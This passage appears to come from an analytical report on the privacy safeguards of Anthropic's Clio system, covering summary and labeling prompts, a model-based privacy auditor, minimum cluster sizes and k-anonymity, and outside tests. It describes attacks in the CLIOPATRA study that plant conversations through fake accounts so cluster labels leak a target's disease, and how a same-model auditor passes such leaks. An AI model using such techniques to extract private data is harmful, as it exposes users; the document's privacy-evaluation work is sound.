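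Within a cluster, however, topic is a much weaker clue. Two conversations about repairing a vintage motorcycle stand out as a likely pair among thousands of unrelated chats. In a cluster about repairing vintage motorcycles, every summary shares that topic, so the model would need a more specific detail to link two of them, such as the same rare engine fault. Pham and colleagues' results therefore probably overstate how easily a labeling model could link conversations inside one cluster.

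A test by Lermen and colleagues is closer in form to cluster labeling, because a model read several summaries side by side. They split Reddit users' comments into two periods a year apart and had a model summarize the most important details from each. They then used embeddings to find the 15 later summaries, out of 10,000, that were most similar to each earlier one. Gemini 3 Pro read all 15 and chose the best match, and another model ranked the chosen matches by plausibility. The full method correctly matched about a third of users, with 99% of its matches correct.

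A model can find the same person among a handful of similar summaries, but each of those summaries drew on hundreds of comments and kept whatever was distinctive about the person. A Clio summary covers one conversation and is supposed to leave out such details.

### Limits on what the call can infer

The experiments differ from a labeling call mainly in how much text the model gets about each person and what it can compare that text with.

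| Setting | Text about one person | What the model or software can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Clio labeling call | Usually one summary of about 28 words | About 99 other summaries |
| *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* | A chat history without self-disclosures | The model's general knowledge |
| Ko and colleagues, AOL test | More than 200 searches | The web |
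| Lermen and colleagues, interviews | One redacted interview | The web |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit test | Details from hundreds of comments | 15 candidate profiles |
| Pham and colleagues | Up to 8,192 tokens of each conversation | Conversations by thousands of other users |

The lack of web access probably matters most for naming people. Tamkin and colleagues describe no search tool in the labeling step, so the model could recognise only people and organisations it remembers from training. It might know of a famous lawsuit or a large employer, but it's much less likely to know which small harbour-town brewery has a buyer.

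The model can't reason before it answers, which may also limit what it can infer. When Lermen and colleagues linked LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, a higher reasoning setting raised the share of users they recovered from 36% to 45% when they required 99% of matches to be right. It made no real difference when they required 90%. If Anthropic now uses a model that reasons before replying for the labeling step, this limit no longer applies.

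Random sampling makes it unlikely that every piece of a scattered fact will reach the same call. If a cluster has $N$ conversations and the call includes 50 of them, the chance that it includes $m$ particular ones is

$$\frac{\binom{N-m}{50-m}}{\binom{N}{50}}\approx\left(\frac{50}{N}\right)^m$$

In a cluster of 100, all six brewery summaries would appear in the same call about 1.3% of the time. In a cluster of 1,000, the chance is about one in 86 million. A particular pair of summaries is more likely to appear together, with a 25% chance in the smaller cluster and about 0.25% in the larger one. The model may not need all six brewery summaries, though. In the cluster of 100, an average of three would appear, which might be enough for a guess. A cluster of 50 or fewer gives no protection of this kind, because the call could include every summary in it.

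The figures also hold only if all six conversations are in the dataset. Clio analyzes a sample of Claude's traffic, so some of the six would probably be missing before clustering started. The figures don't cover the contrastive summaries, which Clio doesn't pick at random.

In the published design, a labeling call also has no memory of earlier ones. If other brewery workers had asked about redundancy pay or breaking a lease, their summaries would probably fall into other clusters, which the model would read in separate calls. If the model inferred that the brewery was closing but labeled the cluster "Write job applications for manufacturing workers", the inference would be lost when the call ended.

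A label of perhaps 50 words is too short to expose many users at once, but naming a user's illness or employer takes only two or three words. *CLIOPATRA* tested a local copy of Clio and found that planted conversations often caused the label to include a target's disease.

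## How well does removing personal details work?

A personal detail can reach a cluster label only if one model keeps it when summarizing the conversation and another keeps it when condensing many summaries into a label. Anthropic instructs the summarizing model to omit such details, reports giving the labeling model the same instruction, and has a privacy auditor check the finished label. In Anthropic's own test, about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries, and no labels contained identifying information. In an outside test on invented medical chats, about half of the summaries still named the patient's disease. These results don't contradict each other, because the first test counted identifying information and the second counted disease names.

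Tamkin and colleagues combine several imperfect safeguards and measure how much private information gets past them, because formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text. K-anonymity, for example, requires each published record to look the same as at least $k-1$ others. That is easy to check in a table of ages and postcodes, but it has no obvious meaning for a two-sentence description. Apart from the minimum cluster size, every safeguard they use depends on a language model's judgment of a text.

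### Instructions for the summaries

Anthropic tells the summarizing model to leave out personally identifiable information, such as names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses. It also bans proper nouns and repeats that ban at the end of the prompt. The model's reply begins with words Anthropic wrote, which introduce a "privacy-preserving answer". Clio's published design includes no pattern-matching software to catch a phone number that the model fails to remove.

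The same prompt tells the model not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive topics, because monitoring requires specific descriptions. One of the sample answers is about a user who asked how to make anthrax. The model should leave out the user's identity but keep the request, so a summary can mention an illness, a debt or a crime as long as it doesn't reveal whose it was. In a separate accuracy check of 200 summaries, staff found that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests but typically kept the more harmful ones.

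Besides the Jailbreak summary, two of the other five WildChat summaries that Tamkin and colleagues print also break the ban on proper nouns. One names Minecraft, and the other, about a history quiz, names England, which also breaks the prompt's separate ban on locations. A summary about the American colonists would be hard to write without mentioning England, and the six summaries are illustrations, not a random sample. But if the model uses its own judgment about which names are harmless, the protection depends on how good that judgment is.

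### The instruction missing from the labeling prompt

The printed labeling prompt lacks the privacy instruction that Tamkin and colleagues mention in three other places. They print the prompt in full except for the slot for extra requirements, and the requirement they give for user requests covers only the grammar of the name.

Either the printed prompt is incomplete or the paper describes it wrongly, and the rest of the paper doesn't make clear which. *CLIOPATRA*, an outside test, used the printed prompt with the requirement for user requests in its local copy of Clio, so the labeling model received no privacy instruction. If Anthropic's real prompt has one, Anthropic's labels may disclose less than the local copy's did.

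Asking for a name that reflects most of the statements gives some protection, since a detail from one user in fifty doesn't belong in such a name. But Anthropic sets no similar rule for the two-sentence description, which could include a detail from only one or two summaries. Anthropic also supplies the start of the reply, which commits the model to a descriptive answer but doesn't mention privacy.

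A specific label is more useful to an analyst but more likely to reveal personal details. Anthropic's prompts favour specific labels, particularly for harmful topics, and Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 appendix that this affects the results. For example, a label may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Labels also tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations in a cluster, so a label can sound worse than the cluster's typical conversation.

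Anthropic presents this as a warning about accuracy, but it also affects privacy. Grouping conversations protects users only if the label describes what the conversations have in common. Suppose a cluster holds fifty requests for advice about family arguments, and two of the users mention violence. A description that focuses on the violence is mostly about those two people. It doesn't name them, but being grouped with the other forty-eight no longer protects them.

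Privacy rules can also hide useful information. Tamkin and colleagues note that their safeguards may hide some important clusters, including discussions of certain public figures or organisations. After the Imperial College specialists linked a cluster to an open-source project, Anthropic planned to have the model repeat fewer distinctive phrases in its descriptions. This change will probably also make some labels less informative.

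### The privacy auditor

Anthropic treats an auditor score of 3 or more as acceptable.

| Score | What the text reveals | An example from the Clio paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It could single out a person or a small group | A named man's argument with his girlfriend, who is also named |
| 2 | It could identify a specific organisation or community | A jingle for a startup called Golden Gate Widgets and Gadgets |
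| 3 | It could narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people | An email inviting family to visit Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | It could identify someone only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | It contains no identifying details | The difference between lists and sets in Python |

In 2024 the auditor was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same version that wrote the labels. Anthropic set its temperature to 0.05 so it would give nearly the same score each time. The auditor had to write a justification before the score, whereas the labeling model had to write its labels without reasoning first.

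The auditor's prompt includes twelve scored examples, which show that the scale measures only how easily a text could identify someone and ignores how much harm a disclosure would do. A description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm gets a 5, the same score as a description of fellowship programs for doctors. The scale also exempts public figures, since questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris get a 5 even though they contain proper nouns.

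The line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear in places. The prompt defines a 1 as text that contains names, locations or proper nouns. Taken literally, this definition would give the Springfield email a 1, but the paper's table gives it a 3. Another example in the prompt, a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town in Maine, gets a 2. These two cases fall on either side of the cut-off, and the auditor has to infer the difference from a handful of examples.

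The auditor also reads each label without the summaries behind it, so it can't distinguish a detail that applies to the whole cluster from one that came from a single user. A description that mentions caring for a parent after a stroke while living abroad might fit sixty people or only one. The auditor doesn't compare labels with each other either. If one label mentioned job applications from brewery workers and another mentioned the sale of a family drinks business, each could pass, but an analyst who read both might connect them.

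### What Anthropic measured

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on text from three stages of the pipeline. The auditor gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster labels got a 5, and the rest got a 4.

If the sample held 5,000 conversations, about 500 contained identifying information and about 75 summaries still did. The summarizing step therefore removed it roughly 85% of the time. The privacy instruction may not account for all of this large improvement. The paper's cost estimate assumes that an average conversation is 1,000 tokens long, and the printed summaries average 28 words. Shortening a text that much would remove most names and addresses even without an instruction to remove them. Tamkin and colleagues report no run without the instruction, so we don't know how much it contributed.

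A rate of 1.5% is low for a single summary, but a labeling call reads many. If the summaries with identifying information were spread evenly, the chance that a random fifty would include at least one is

$$1-(1-0.015)^{50}\approx 0.53$$

With the fifty contrastive summaries added, the chance rises to about 78%. In practice, the summaries that Anthropic's auditor would reject as labels would be spread unevenly, since clusters about résumés probably contain many and clusters about Python hardly any. Fewer calls would therefore be affected, but some of those would contain several. Either way, the labeling model must routinely read such summaries.

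The result for labels is harder to assess because the paper doesn't give the number of labels the auditor scored. It is also inconsistent about the number of conversations in the privacy test. The main text and the privacy appendix give 5,000, but a table of all the paper's runs lists 25,000. Perhaps the researchers sampled 25,000 and scored 5,000 of them, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

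The number of labels matters because a small sample can easily contain no failures by luck. If a share $p$ of all labels were unsafe, the chance of finding none among $n$ labels would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If each cluster holds 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would give 50 labels, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 5.8%. With 25,000 conversations, the test would have 250 labels and could rule out rates above about 1.2%. In a run that produced 1,000 labels, those rates would mean about 58 and 12 unsafe labels. The true number could well be zero, but this test is too small to show that.

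The sampling method also affects the starting figure of 10%. For this test, Anthropic sampled Claude's replies at random and took the conversations they came from, so a conversation with forty replies was much more likely to be included than one with two. Since people probably disclose more in long conversations, the share across all conversations may be lower than 10%.

### How reliable is the auditor?

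All these figures are the auditor's scores, so they are only as accurate as the auditor. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples, 607 safe and 630 unsafe. The safe examples were real cluster labels. The unsafe ones were safe labels that models and human annotators had subtly edited to add fictional private information such as names, addresses and financial details. The auditor put 98% of the examples on the correct side of the cut-off.

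That leaves about 25 mistakes. The paper doesn't report how many were missed disclosures and how many were false alarms. Even if all were missed disclosures, the auditor would have caught about 96% of the unsafe labels, which is a good result for text of this kind.

The weakness is in how the researchers made the examples. Someone adding private information to a label will add something that looks private. A leak in a real label is more likely to be a combination of ordinary details, such as a rare job, a small island and a recent accident, and the test may contain few of these. Also, if the curators missed a subtle disclosure in a real label and marked the label safe, an auditor that missed it too would have been scored as correct.

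The researchers also tested the auditor on labels and then used it on whole conversations and summaries. Conversations are far longer than labels, so the auditor may make more mistakes on them, or different ones. It flagged 1.5% of summaries, which is lower than its overall error rate of 2%. If it had wrongly flagged 2% of harmless summaries, it would have reported about 2% even with no real disclosures. Its false alarm rate on summaries must therefore be below 2%, but the paper doesn't show how many of the roughly 75 flagged summaries really identified someone, or how many others the auditor missed.

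Stacking safeguards helps most when they fail independently. Suppose the labeling model let a private detail through in one label out of 100, and the auditor missed 4% of unsafe labels. If the failures were unrelated, a private detail would reach an analyst in only one label out of 2,500. But Anthropic used the same model for both jobs. A detail that the model treats as harmless when it writes a label will probably pass when it checks one, and in the worst case the auditor would catch none of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of correlated failures but don't estimate it. The attacks in *CLIOPATRA* provide some evidence that the risk is real, because the auditor passed every label from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease.

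In a 2026 audit, specialists from Imperial College tried to identify users from the clusters Anthropic was about to publish, and identified no one. This is a better test of the labels than asking a model to grade the text. Anthropic gave the specialists two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic's staff had already read every cluster name and description for privacy problems, so the result doesn't show how well the automatic steps would do alone. It also doesn't cover the summaries, which the specialists never saw.

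### What remained in summaries of medical chats

Before any attack, *CLIOPATRA* measures how often Clio's summarizing prompt removes age, gender, symptoms and disease from a medical conversation.

They built 100 imaginary patients by drawing these details from a synthetic database covering 47 diseases, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a realistic chat for each. In one, the user's father is 47, has had lung cancer and now has trouble breathing. Four small models then summarized the chats using Clio's published prompt. One was Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic used for summaries in 2024. The table gives the percentage of summaries that still contained each detail.

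| Summarizing model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 (8B) | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |

These figures are approximate because they come from only 100 chats. The true rate for diseases with Claude 3 Haiku could plausibly be between 39% and 59%. The chats also contain more personal details than many real ones, since each was written to include all four.

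No model was best at removing every kind of detail. Gemma removed almost all ages, while Claude removed symptoms more often than the other models did. Such differences are to be expected when the prompt lists a few kinds of identifier and ends with "and so on", because that leaves open whether an age or a diagnosis counts.

The 49% and Anthropic's 1.5% measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers a broad sample in which nine out of ten conversations contained nothing identifying, while every chat in the medical test contained all four details. A fairer comparison uses only those of Anthropic's conversations that originally had identifying information, of which about 15% still had it after summarizing. Even then, Anthropic counted texts that could identify a person or an organisation, while *CLIOPATRA* counted specific facts whether or not they identified anyone. A summary about a middle-aged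 man with asthma would count as a leak in the medical test but would probably get a 4 or 5 from the auditor.

A test with more obvious secrets also produced leaks. The researchers wrote 100 chats from a template in which a user asks for an app and gives a company's name and an API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid service. Claude 3 Haiku left the key in 56 of the 100 summaries. This was an unusually hard test, because the user insisted that the name and key appear exactly as written. Still, the key should clearly have been removed, since a random string of 24 characters is useless to an analyst.

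### Is a disease private if nobody knows whose it is?

The medical results matter only if age, gender and disease count as private information, and the two sides disagree about that.

*CLIOPATRA* concedes that Clio's prompts don't mention these attributes. But it argues that Anthropic promised more than the prompts request, since the list of identifiers is open-ended and there would be little reason to add clustering, size limits and an auditor just to delete names and phone numbers. It also points out that these attributes, though common, can act as quasi-identifiers.

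The paper overstates Clio's privacy claim when it says the claim explicitly includes age, gender and diseases. Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify an individual, a small number of people or a specific organisation, without naming those three attributes. Their auditor's example about suicidal thoughts suggests they deliberately left sensitive topics out of the definition.

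In 2026, Anthropic published a threat model describing the harms it wants to prevent and the kind of attacker it has in mind. Under this model, a sensitive fact counts as a harm only if someone can connect it to an identifiable person, small group or organisation. Learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs is not a harm, because nobody can show that a given individual is among them. It would be a harm to learn that a particular person has a serious illness, even if the data never states it directly. Anthropic adds that removing broad patterns would badly damage the research.

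There is also a practical argument for keeping health details in summaries, as Anthropic does. A user who asks whether an inhaler is safe during pregnancy has asked about asthma and pregnancy. Without those details, the summary would be something like "the user asked a health question", and an analyst would learn little from a cluster of such summaries. By contrast, according to *CLIOPATRA*, Google's ATLAS, a system for studying how people use the Gemini assistant, redacts health information at the start, along with contact details and financial records.

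*CLIOPATRA* describes an attack in which someone who already knows a person's age, gender and one symptom tries to learn their disease. Anthropic's threat model would also count a successful attack as a harm. They disagree only on whether a disease in a summary is already a failure, as *CLIOPATRA* holds, or becomes one when somebody connects it to a person, as Anthropic holds. Anthropic's view makes more sense as a definition, because a disease that isn't connected to anyone harms nobody. But the summary still gives an attacker the disease, and the attacker may already know enough to connect it to a person.

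Anthropic and *CLIOPATRA* both base their assumptions about what an attacker knows on the UK data regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person determined to identify someone. Anthropic assumes this intruder can use the web, public records, social media and the best available AI models, but has only the information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain. *CLIOPATRA* also allows for facts learned from a friend. This difference matters for medical details because a former partner, relative or manager may know a person's age, symptoms and habits without looking anything up, and is more likely than a stranger to care about the diagnosis.

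Anthropic's threat model is also stricter than its 2024 auditor about sensitive topics. Anthropic writes that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters little if the topic is swimming, and much more if it is ending a relationship. The auditor accepts any text that fits a few thousand people, whatever the topic. If Anthropic applied its threat model to the auditor's scale, a label about suicidal thoughts would have to meet a higher standard than one about Python.

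The threat model covers only the data that Anthropic releases to outside researchers, not the company's internal use of the system, so it sets no standard for the summaries in a labeling call. If a call's fifty summaries came from conversations like the invented medical chats, about 25 would name a disease, 26 would give a gender and 11 would give an age. None of these details would count as a failure unless they appeared in the label.

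## How well do minimum cluster sizes work?

A minimum cluster size works well to keep analysts from reading a label based on a single person's conversations. It does much less to prevent other disclosures, because it counts the accounts behind a label without checking how many of them fit the label's details. We also don't know how much the rule adds to Clio's other safeguards, since Tamkin and colleagues scored raw conversations, summaries and finished labels for privacy but didn't test the system without the size rule.

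### Why count both accounts and conversations?

Suppose a landlord asks Claude about the same dispute with a tenant in 120 separate conversations. K-means could easily group those conversations into their own cluster, and the label would then describe one person's legal trouble. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster would remove it, but requiring only a minimum number of conversations would not.

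A minimum number of conversations adds less than a minimum number of accounts, because every account in a cluster contributes at least one conversation. A cluster with 50 accounts has at least 50 conversations, so the conversation minimum matters only if it is higher than the account minimum. It then removes clusters of many people who each had one conversation, which probably improves the reliability of the results more than it improves privacy.

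Tamkin and colleagues write that a cluster must exceed both minimums, and Anthropic confirms in its 2026 appendix that a cluster is dropped if it falls short on either. In a plain-language account of Clio, Anthropic instead describes a minimum number of "unique users or conversations". Read literally, the "or" would let the landlord's cluster through, but it is probably loose wording, since the two more detailed documents both require a cluster to meet both minimums.

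A cluster can meet the minimums for both accounts and conversations and still be mostly about one person. If 50 other people each asked one question about a tenancy dispute, the landlord's cluster would have 51 accounts and 170 conversations, 120 of them the landlord's. Clio samples conversations from the cluster at random, so about 35 of the 50 summaries used to write the label would be the landlord's. Statistical agencies guard against this with a dominance rule, which blocks a figure when one or two contributors account for most of it. Clio's published design has no such rule, but using at most one summary per account would have a similar effect. Clusters this lopsided are probably rare, since Clio analyzes only a sample of Claude's traffic and few people would have 120 conversations in it.

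The rule also counts each account as a different person. Someone who opens many accounts can fill a cluster with fake users, and the attack in *CLIOPATRA* depends on this.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is based on k-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002 as a standard for publishing tables of personal records. The publisher decides which columns are quasi-identifiers, such as age and postcode. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in those columns appears in at least $k$ rows. If a combination is too rare, the publisher makes the values coarser, for example by replacing "43" with "40–49", or removes those rows.

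This invented table is k-anonymous for $k=3$, with age and area as the quasi-identifiers.

| Age | Area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | North | Asthma |
| 30–39 | North | Migraine |
| 30–39 | North | Diabetes |
| 40–49 | South | Hepatitis |
| 40–49 | South | Hepatitis |
| 40–49 | South | Hepatitis |

Someone who knows that a 34-year-old neighbour from the north is in the table can't tell which of the first three rows is the neighbour's.

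Tamkin and colleagues point out that such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. Free text has no columns, so nobody can list the quasi-identifiers in advance. A two-sentence description might mention a job, a hobby, a family event or a kind of town, and any of these could help identify someone. There is also no standard way to generalize a sentence until it matches $k-1$ others. Nearly every summary is unique as written, so a strict rule would reject almost all of them.

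Clio's minimum cluster size, like k-anonymity, is meant to hide each person in a group, but it gives a weaker guarantee. In a k-anonymous table, every published combination of quasi-identifiers matches at least $k$ people. Clio only requires that a label come from a cluster with enough accounts, so a phrase in the label may apply to just one of them.

### When everyone in the cluster shares the secret

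The last three rows of the table show a weakness in k-anonymity called the homogeneity problem. Anyone who knows that a 45-year-old colleague from the south is in the table learns that the colleague has hepatitis, since all three matching rows list it. A later standard, l-diversity, addresses this problem. In its simplest form, it also requires each group of matching rows to contain at least $l$ different values in the sensitive column. The first three rows meet this standard for $l=3$, but the last three fail it even for $l=2$.

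Clio can't adopt l-diversity without defeating its purpose, because l-diversity requires a mix of sensitive values within each group. K-means groups people who asked for similar things, and the label describes what they have in common. In a cluster of 500 people who want to know how to leave a violent partner, everyone shares that sensitive request by design, and mixing in unrelated requests would make the cluster worse.

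This does no harm as long as nobody can tell who is in the cluster. An outsider who reads the label usually can't, because Clio samples conversations at random and publishes no account names. The colleague with hepatitis was exposed only because someone already knew he was in the table.

The danger is greater when the shared fact also shows who the members are. Suppose 80 students at one small college ask for help appealing the same exam result, and the label describes the exam closely enough to identify the college. The cluster might pass a minimum of 50 accounts, yet the label would reveal the same sensitive fact about every student in it. A large cluster can make the disclosure worse, because 80 similar requests are stronger evidence than three that something went wrong with the exam.

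After the Imperial College specialists linked a cluster to an open-source project, Anthropic wrote that a higher minimum number of users was the most effective remedy and that it would raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies. This should hide a tool with few users, because there would be too few of them to form a cluster. It wouldn't hide a tool that thousands of people use, but naming such a popular tool reveals very little about any one of them.

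Published breakdowns of a cluster can create the same problem. If Anthropic reported that every conversation in a cluster showed high frustration, anyone who knew that a person was in the cluster would also know that the person had been frustrated. Anthropic also hides any overlap between two clusters that has too few users, but a reader can sometimes recover a hidden figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations. If 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, exactly one shows high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. Subtracting one study's figures from another's wouldn't work, because each study uses its own random sample and time window. Anthropic would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample.

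The harm depends on the topic, so a single minimum will be too strict for some clusters or too lax for others. When Anthropic judges attacks, it treats narrowing someone down to twenty possible people as more worrying if the topic is a breakup than if it is swimming, but it doesn't describe a higher minimum for sensitive clusters.

Smart Reports, another Anthropic product, does set limits by topic. It summarizes how a company's employees use Claude, and a manager may know everyone on a team, so grouping people together would do little to hide who they are. According to *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail*, an article in the French technology publication Clubic, the tool writes no summary of a session about health, politics, religion, union activity, private life or a harassment complaint. Those sessions count only towards overall statistics, and companies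 can't switch this protection off.

### One unusual summary in a large cluster

Even in a varied cluster, the label could repeat a detail from one person's summary. For that to happen, the labeling model has to read the summary, and a larger cluster makes this less likely. Clio samples 50 summaries from the cluster, so in a cluster of $N$ conversations the chance that it picks a given one is

$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{50}{N}\right)$$

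| Conversations in the cluster | Chance that the model reads a given summary |
|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 100% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

With a minimum of 50 conversations, sampling would therefore give no protection in the smallest clusters that pass. With a minimum of 500, nine out of ten members of the smallest clusters would have no influence on the label.

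These odds are for one question, but Clio can answer several open-ended questions about the same conversations, and it clusters the answers to each question separately. If a study asked four questions and a user's summary was in a cluster of 500 for each, the chance that the model would read at least one of the user's four summaries would be about 34%.

In a larger cluster, the label is less likely to expose any particular person, but the chance that it exposes someone stays about the same. If 2% of the summaries in a cluster contain an identifying detail, a sample of fifty will include one of them on average, whether the cluster has 500 conversations or 50,000. Users as a whole benefit because larger clusters mean fewer labels. In a run of 100,000 conversations, moving from clusters of 100 to clusters of 500 would cut the number of labels from 1,000 to 200, and the number of summaries the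 model reads from inside the clusters from 50,000 to 10,000.

Raising the minimum cluster size discards more small clusters but doesn't make the remaining ones larger. Someone in a surviving cluster of 500 still has a 10% chance of being sampled. To make the clusters larger, Anthropic would have to set k-means to form fewer of them.

### Can the model still read summaries from discarded clusters?

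A discarded cluster gets no published label, but the labeling model might still read its members' summaries among the 50 contrastive summaries it receives when labeling another cluster. Tamkin and colleagues list the size rule before the labeling step, which suggests that Clio discards small clusters first, but they don't say whether it also removes those clusters' summaries from the pool of contrasts.

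The reconstruction of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* doesn't prevent this. It samples both the cluster's summaries and the contrasting summaries before checking whether the cluster is big enough, and it takes the contrasting summaries from the whole dataset. The reconstruction reflects how outside researchers read the design, and Anthropic's own code may work differently.

If Anthropic's code works the same way, the model could be more likely to read a summary from a discarded cluster than one from a cluster it names. Suppose eight people ask about a very rare inherited disease, and their small cluster lies next to a cluster of 400 people who want help with genetic test results. Each of the 400 summaries has a 12.5% chance of being sampled. Clio uses the nearest summaries outside the larger cluster as contrasts, so if the eight are among the 50 nearest to its centre, the model will read all of them.

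The details probably wouldn't reach an analyst, since the prompt specifies that the contrasts are not part of the group. But the model would still read eight similar, unusual medical summaries from the people the size rule should protect most. Anthropic could prevent this by removing discarded clusters before picking the contrasts, though the contrasts would then be slightly less similar to the group.

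### A test with planted secrets

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a minimum cluster size together with a filter that removes identifying text. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing a canary, a made-up secret that is easy to search for. The canaries were email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and short unique phrases. Mehta then used k-means to sort the conversations into 54 clusters, using embeddings based on word frequencies.

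Mehta describes two ways to summarize a cluster, listing its most characteristic words or quoting examples from its conversations, but reports results only for the second. Mehta ran that method once without protection and once with two defenses. These were a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a set of search patterns that found and masked identifying strings in the summaries.

| | No defenses | Minimum of 25 plus masking |
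|---|---|---|
| Published clusters | 54 | 32 |
| Published clusters with at least one canary in their conversations | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters whose summary revealed a canary | 50 | 0 |
| Canaries in the conversations of published clusters | 1,835 | 1,699 |
| Canaries revealed | 51 | 0 |
| Strings that looked like emails, phone numbers or ZIP codes | 17, 20 and 27 | 0, 0 and 0 |

Without defenses, 96% of the clusters that contained a canary revealed one. This is not very surprising, since a summary that quotes users will repeat whatever is in the quotation. Clio's labeling model instead writes its own description from summaries that another model has already condensed, so we can't infer much about Clio from this rate.

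The rate is also higher than quoting alone would explain. Quoting one random conversation from each cluster would have revealed a canary in about 31 of the 52 clusters. Quoting several would have revealed more than one canary in many of the summaries, but the total was only 51 canaries in 50 clusters. The program seems to have favoured conversations with canaries, and Mehta doesn't explain how it chose its examples.

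Mehta didn't test the two defenses separately and suggests doing so as future work, but the published figures let us estimate what the size rule would have done alone. In the first run, all but two of the clusters with canaries revealed one. Both runs used the same conversations, embedding method and clustering method, so they probably produced the same clusters. If so, at least 30 of the 32 clusters that passed the minimum revealed canaries before the masking. With the size rule alone, between 94% and 100% of the published clusters would have leaked, about the same rate as with no defense. The rule would have kept 18 to 20 leaking clusters out of the results, and the masking would have had to stop the remaining leaks.

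The masking had an easy task because, according to Mehta's description, its patterns covered email addresses, phone numbers, ZIP codes and "canary-like" strings, and a filter designed to match the planted secrets will find them. The code printed in the paper contains only the first three patterns and includes a comment that addresses are hard to catch.

The scoring was also lenient, because the test counted a leak only if the whole canary appeared exactly as planted. If a planted address ended in a ZIP code, masking just the ZIP code would have counted as a success, even with the street and house number still visible. Mehta acknowledges that such patterns miss descriptions, for example of a developer from Palo Alto who posted about a startup on a certain date. A system like Clio is most likely to leak descriptions, since its summaries are already supposed to leave out names and numbers.

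The benchmark shows that a minimum cluster size can't make up for a summary that copies from individuals. Mehta tested only a minimum of 25, so the results don't show whether that is a good choice. The minimum also counts conversations instead of users, so the landlord's 120 conversations would have met it.

### How large is large enough?

Neither the Clio paper nor the 2026 appendix gives Anthropic's minimums. In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic requires each insight to represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs" but gives no number. The minimums that are public vary widely and come from rules with different purposes.

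| Where the number appears | Minimum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's note on Clio | 1,000 users per cluster | Privacy, as a goal |
| *CLIOPATRA*'s local copy of Clio | 50 conversations per cluster | A setting for the experiments |
| *CanaryBench* | 25 conversations per cluster | Privacy |
| Anthropic Economic Index data | 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state | Probably reliable statistics |

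OpenAI's rule of 100 users falls between these figures.

The goal of 1,000 users doesn't fit Tamkin and colleagues' published results. They ran Clio on a million conversations and found thousands of task clusters. If there were at least 2,000 clusters, the average cluster had at most 500 conversations. The minimum can't be higher than the average, so it must have been 500 or lower in that run, unless they counted clusters before applying the size rule. Anthropic may have meant the higher figure for other uses or for later.

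The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Its minimums for countries and states are listed in notes to a copy of the data on Baselight, a data-sharing site. The notes don't describe the minimums as privacy limits, and they list a separate label, "not_classified", for data that Anthropic removed for privacy or couldn't classify. Percentages for a country with fewer than 200 conversations would be very unstable, which is reason enough for a minimum. The minimums also count conversations, so they don't guarantee any particular number of people.

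Breaking conversations down by location makes small groups more likely. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for geographic analysis among its protections against misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* report added a geographic analysis of Claude conversations. Anthropic's January 2026 report includes over 3,000 work tasks, and crossing that many tasks with 50 states would give over 150,000 combinations. A million conversations would average fewer than seven per combination, even if they all came from the United States. A minimum of 100 conversations per state doesn't protect a combination that has only three conversations, so each combination needs its own minimum.

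### The cost in rare uses

In the same January 2026 report, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of the conversations, and nearly 3,000 others shared the remaining 76%, or about 0.025% each. A sample of 250,000 conversations, about the size that each outside group used in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, would include roughly 64 conversations for each of these others on average, so a minimum of 100 would remove a task of average size. These are preset tasks, not clusters, but uses that people think up themselves are probably just as spread out.

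Sampling raises the effective threshold. To reach 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a use has to account for one conversation in 5,000. If the sample covered one fortieth of Claude's traffic in that period, the use would have to occur about 2,000 times before an analyst could see it. This is good for privacy, because a cluster of 50 then represents a much larger group, but it may mean that analysts notice a new kind of fraud too late.

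Tamkin and colleagues accept as a basic limit that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without a minimum cluster size.

A minimum cluster size doesn't remove every rare conversation, because some end up in large clusters. K-means assigns every summary to a cluster, so a lone request about an unusual poison may join 600 requests about pest control. The label probably won't mention it, and the analyst will miss it, but the summary has a one in twelve chance of being included in the labeling call.

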